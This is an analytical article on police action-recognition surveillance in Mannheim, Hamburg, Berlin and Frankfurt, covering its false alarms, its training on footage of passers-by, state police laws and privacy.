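In the critical commentary *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah*, Kurz (2026) reports that the software now analyses footage from 59 of Mannheim's 72 cameras around the clock. The police have acknowledged false alarms every day and described the daily error rate as in the "lower double-digit range". Kurz reads this as a percentage. If 15% of alarms are false, the software helps considerably. If the police meant 15 false alarms a day, only about one alarm in nine would be correct, even if the software caught every incident the officers notice. The police did not tell Kurz how many alarms there were in 2025, so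 outsiders can't tell which reading is correct.

The Hansaplatz test produced eleven police-relevant incidents in three months, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance*. With four cameras, that is about one incident per camera every 33 days. The value of the test depends on whether those eleven useful alerts came with 20 false ones or 2,000. Kurz notes that the Hamburg police evaluated the test themselves.

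In September 2025, Hamburg began a longer trial that also covers Hachmannplatz, next to the central station. OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, credits the system with detecting a dangerous assault in time for the police to intervene. This suggests the software can detect a real attack, but one success isn't enough to calculate a detection rate.

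The best-known mistake is confusing a hug with an attack. Berlinboxx's *KI-gestützte Videoüberwachung in Berlin* reports that a representative of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that campaigns on privacy, told a committee of Berlin's parliament that the software in Mannheim and Hamburg had trouble telling the two apart. AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance* also describes hugs that the system reported to the police. The confusion is plausible because two people who hug hide many of each other's joints from the camera, as do two people who wrestle. Neither source gives a frequency for these errors.

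Even published percentages need checking. Hamburg's underground operator, Hochbahn, is running a separate trial, and in April 2026 the city government reported that the trial software detected crowded and empty platforms 100% of the time with 0% false alarms. In October a Hochbahn manager told a parliamentary committee that some of these zeros related to measured times, not percentages. Kurz's *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* (2026) adds that there were no case numbers behind the percentages and that Hochbahn has no final report. It also says that the Mannheim police could not name any offence their software had helped to solve or prevent.

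Nobody has published an independent evaluation of the Mannheim system. The ministry promised one, with scientists involved, for early 2027.

### Training on people who happen to walk past

Software needs many examples of fights, but fights are rare even in places with a lot of crime, so in 2020 the Mannheim police filmed 136 scripted scenes. Officers have since acted out about 2,000, and the police plan 10,000. Kurz doubts that officers pretending to fight move like people in real fights.

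The police therefore use real footage as well. In its 2023 reply, the ministry said the software also learns when an officer confirms a real alarm in daily use. In its 2025 reply, it called sufficient real data an elementary component of the training. *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports that a different product in Berlin learns from AI-generated videos and from data on people under surveillance.

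The police have a reasonable case for this. Software trained only on footage of actors will probably make more mistakes on a real square, and each mistake can send an officer to someone who was hugging a friend. Better training could reduce these mistakes.

But the people in the footage never agreed to take part, and the stick figures don't protect them well here. Someone has to look at a scene to confirm that it shows an attack, and the clips most useful for training show people at their worst moments. The purpose also changes, because a camera that the police put up to prevent crime on one square now helps to develop a product that the Mannheim police may pass on to every police force in Germany.

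Hamburg's first test avoided the problem by running the Mannheim models without further training, to see whether they worked in another city. A buyer can insist on the same arrangement, or on training only with volunteers and scripted scenes. If a force wants to train on real alarms, the assessor should ask whether it stores video or only joint positions, who can open the files, and when it deletes them.

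### What the state laws permit

In Germany, the states write most of the rules for the police. Baden-Württemberg's police act lets only the police analyse footage automatically, and only to find behaviour that suggests a criminal offence. Read literally, that limit also rules out searching for faces, because a face is not behaviour.

At the launch, the interior minister listed falling among the patterns that indicate crime, along with hitting, kicking and running, according to a statement printed by Rheinneckarblog. But the law in Mannheim does not allow the software to look for someone who has collapsed from a heart attack. The state government has considered adding this use to the law, and it is the least controversial use of action recognition. Of the 334 interventions in 2023, only 185 concerned a suspected crime. Most of the others involved people who were drunk, ill or helpless, or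 similar situations.

Berlin's parliament passed its own rules in December 2025 with the *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025). The police may look for behaviour that suggests an offence or an accident. Martin Matz, a Social Democrat, read out the limits at a hearing in June 2026, according to the transcript, *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2026). An alert can't trigger police measures automatically. The law also rules out automated remote biometric identification and using the footage to test or train software for it.

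This barrier is clearer than Baden-Württemberg's, but it has two gaps. The ban on training covers only software for biometric identification, so the police can still train behaviour detection on passers-by. The same reform also allows the police to compare biometric data with publicly accessible data such as pictures on the internet, as the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, discusses in its comments on the bill. Officers with a clip of an unknown suspect may therefore be able to use that data to look for the suspect's name.

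Continuous operation began in late October 2026 with about 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction in Kreuzberg (Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*). The software comes from the company Staige. Unlike a pure skeleton system, it also analyses the whole video image to assess the context of a movement, according to Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte*. So an assurance that the software works with stick figures is only partly true, even of the data the algorithm processes.

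Kottbusser Tor is also a zone where knives and weapons are banned and police may check people without a specific reason, so the officer at the screen can send a patrol to ask for someone's papers without first recognising an offence. One of the people Schwarzbeck saw there sleeps on a mattress in the open, and software that detects people on the ground would probably flag him whenever he lies down.

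Berlin's government plans no external study of the software. In *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2026), it argues that the product is not experimental and that many customers already use it. The police and the contractor will assess the software together. Its use by other customers does not show that it works at Kottbusser Tor, and the contractor has an interest in the result.

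The law may not last. The Left and the Greens have challenged it before Berlin's constitutional court, and after the September election both parties entered talks with the Social Democrats about governing the city. The Left wants the cameras removed.

### Hesse and Frankfurt

Unlike Berlin, Hesse has a police law that allows live facial recognition as well as behaviour detection. The police already use live facial recognition in the quarter around Frankfurt's main station. The AI Act still applies, so they may use it only under the Act's exceptions to the ban on live identification.

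Hesse's interior minister, Roman Poseck, has called the Mannheim model exemplary. If his police add it in Frankfurt, the stick figures will do little for the privacy of passers-by. The action classifier will ignore their faces, but a separate facial recognition program will compute a template from each face the camera captures at high enough resolution.

Baden-Württemberg may become the first German state to combine live facial recognition with behaviour analysis. Its new coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats agreed in May 2026 to introduce cameras that do both, and Logan writes in *New German CCTV will use facial recognition and behaviour analysis* that no other German state does both at once. The state had earlier presented stick figures as an alternative to facial recognition. The coalition agreement is only a plan, but a buyer who relied on the 2018 promise that the Mannheim technology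 does not work with faces should now ask for that limit in writing.

*Videoüberwachung in Mannheim* (2018), a set of slides for a public meeting that June, ruled out facial recognition but included "multi-camera tracking" in the plan, an earlier hint of wider ambitions. The slides don't show that anyone built the tracking system.

### Whom the stick figures protect

The city of Mannheim argues that the software could make surveillance less intrusive, because officers would look only at scenes that may involve a crime. Markus Müller of Fraunhofer goes further and imagines police watching public places through live footage of stick figures. Schwarzbeck, a critic of the system, accepts that the conversion probably removes faces, skin colour and tattoos from the analysis. That is an advantage over an officer who chooses whom to watch.

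Supporters also cite surveys by Heidelberg University's criminology institute. In 2022 and 2023, 58% of nearly 5,500 respondents in Mannheim said video surveillance made them feel safer. In the 2020 survey, 95% said they did not restrict their behaviour in the monitored areas and 6% avoided them. The ministry adds that those who did change their behaviour tended to have little respect for rules, and counts this as a success. But the software was not yet alerting officers in live operation at the time, so the answers are mostly about the cameras, not the software. The woman Schwarzbeck told about the software on Mannheim's market square immediately felt the urge to watch what she did, though nothing suggests she had broken any rule.

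In Kurz's interview *„Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet“* (2026), Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, warns that people are losing the ability to use public space anonymously. She says regulators have to examine several aspects of such systems, including the training data, the detection rates, the risk of discrimination and whether the anonymisation works. It is still unclear whether it does, since tests on laboratory data show that people can be identified from their skeletons.

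The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) objects to the whole approach. In EDRi's *New win against biometric mass surveillance in Germany* (2021), it described a plan for behaviour analysis in Karlsruhe as biometric mass surveillance. The city dropped the plan after the club intervened. The label goes too far as a description of current law, but it is more accurate as a warning about what the police can do with the footage.

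In Mannheim, converting people to stick figures limits what the classifier uses, which protects passers-by from some kinds of automated judgement, but it doesn't change what officers can see. They can watch everyone on the ordinary screens, see faces after an alert, and review the recordings for days afterwards.

With a real black monitor, officers would see video only when the software raised an alert. The 59 cameras produce 1,416 hours of video a day. If the software raised 50 alerts a day and each showed one minute of video, officers would see 50 minutes of it. This would greatly improve privacy if the police also stopped recording everything else or locked the recordings away. Müller's version, which shows officers only skeletons, would protect people further, but without the picture officers would find it hard to tell a hug from an attack.

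When no video officer is on duty in Mannheim, alerts go to the head of operations, and the software monitors the squares while nobody may be watching the screens. This already comes close to the black monitor. The evaluation due in 2027 could show whether the police can do without the ordinary screens during the day, by counting the incidents that officers noticed and the software missed. If there are many such incidents, the police will want to keep watching, and the stick figures will remain an addition to conventional surveillance.
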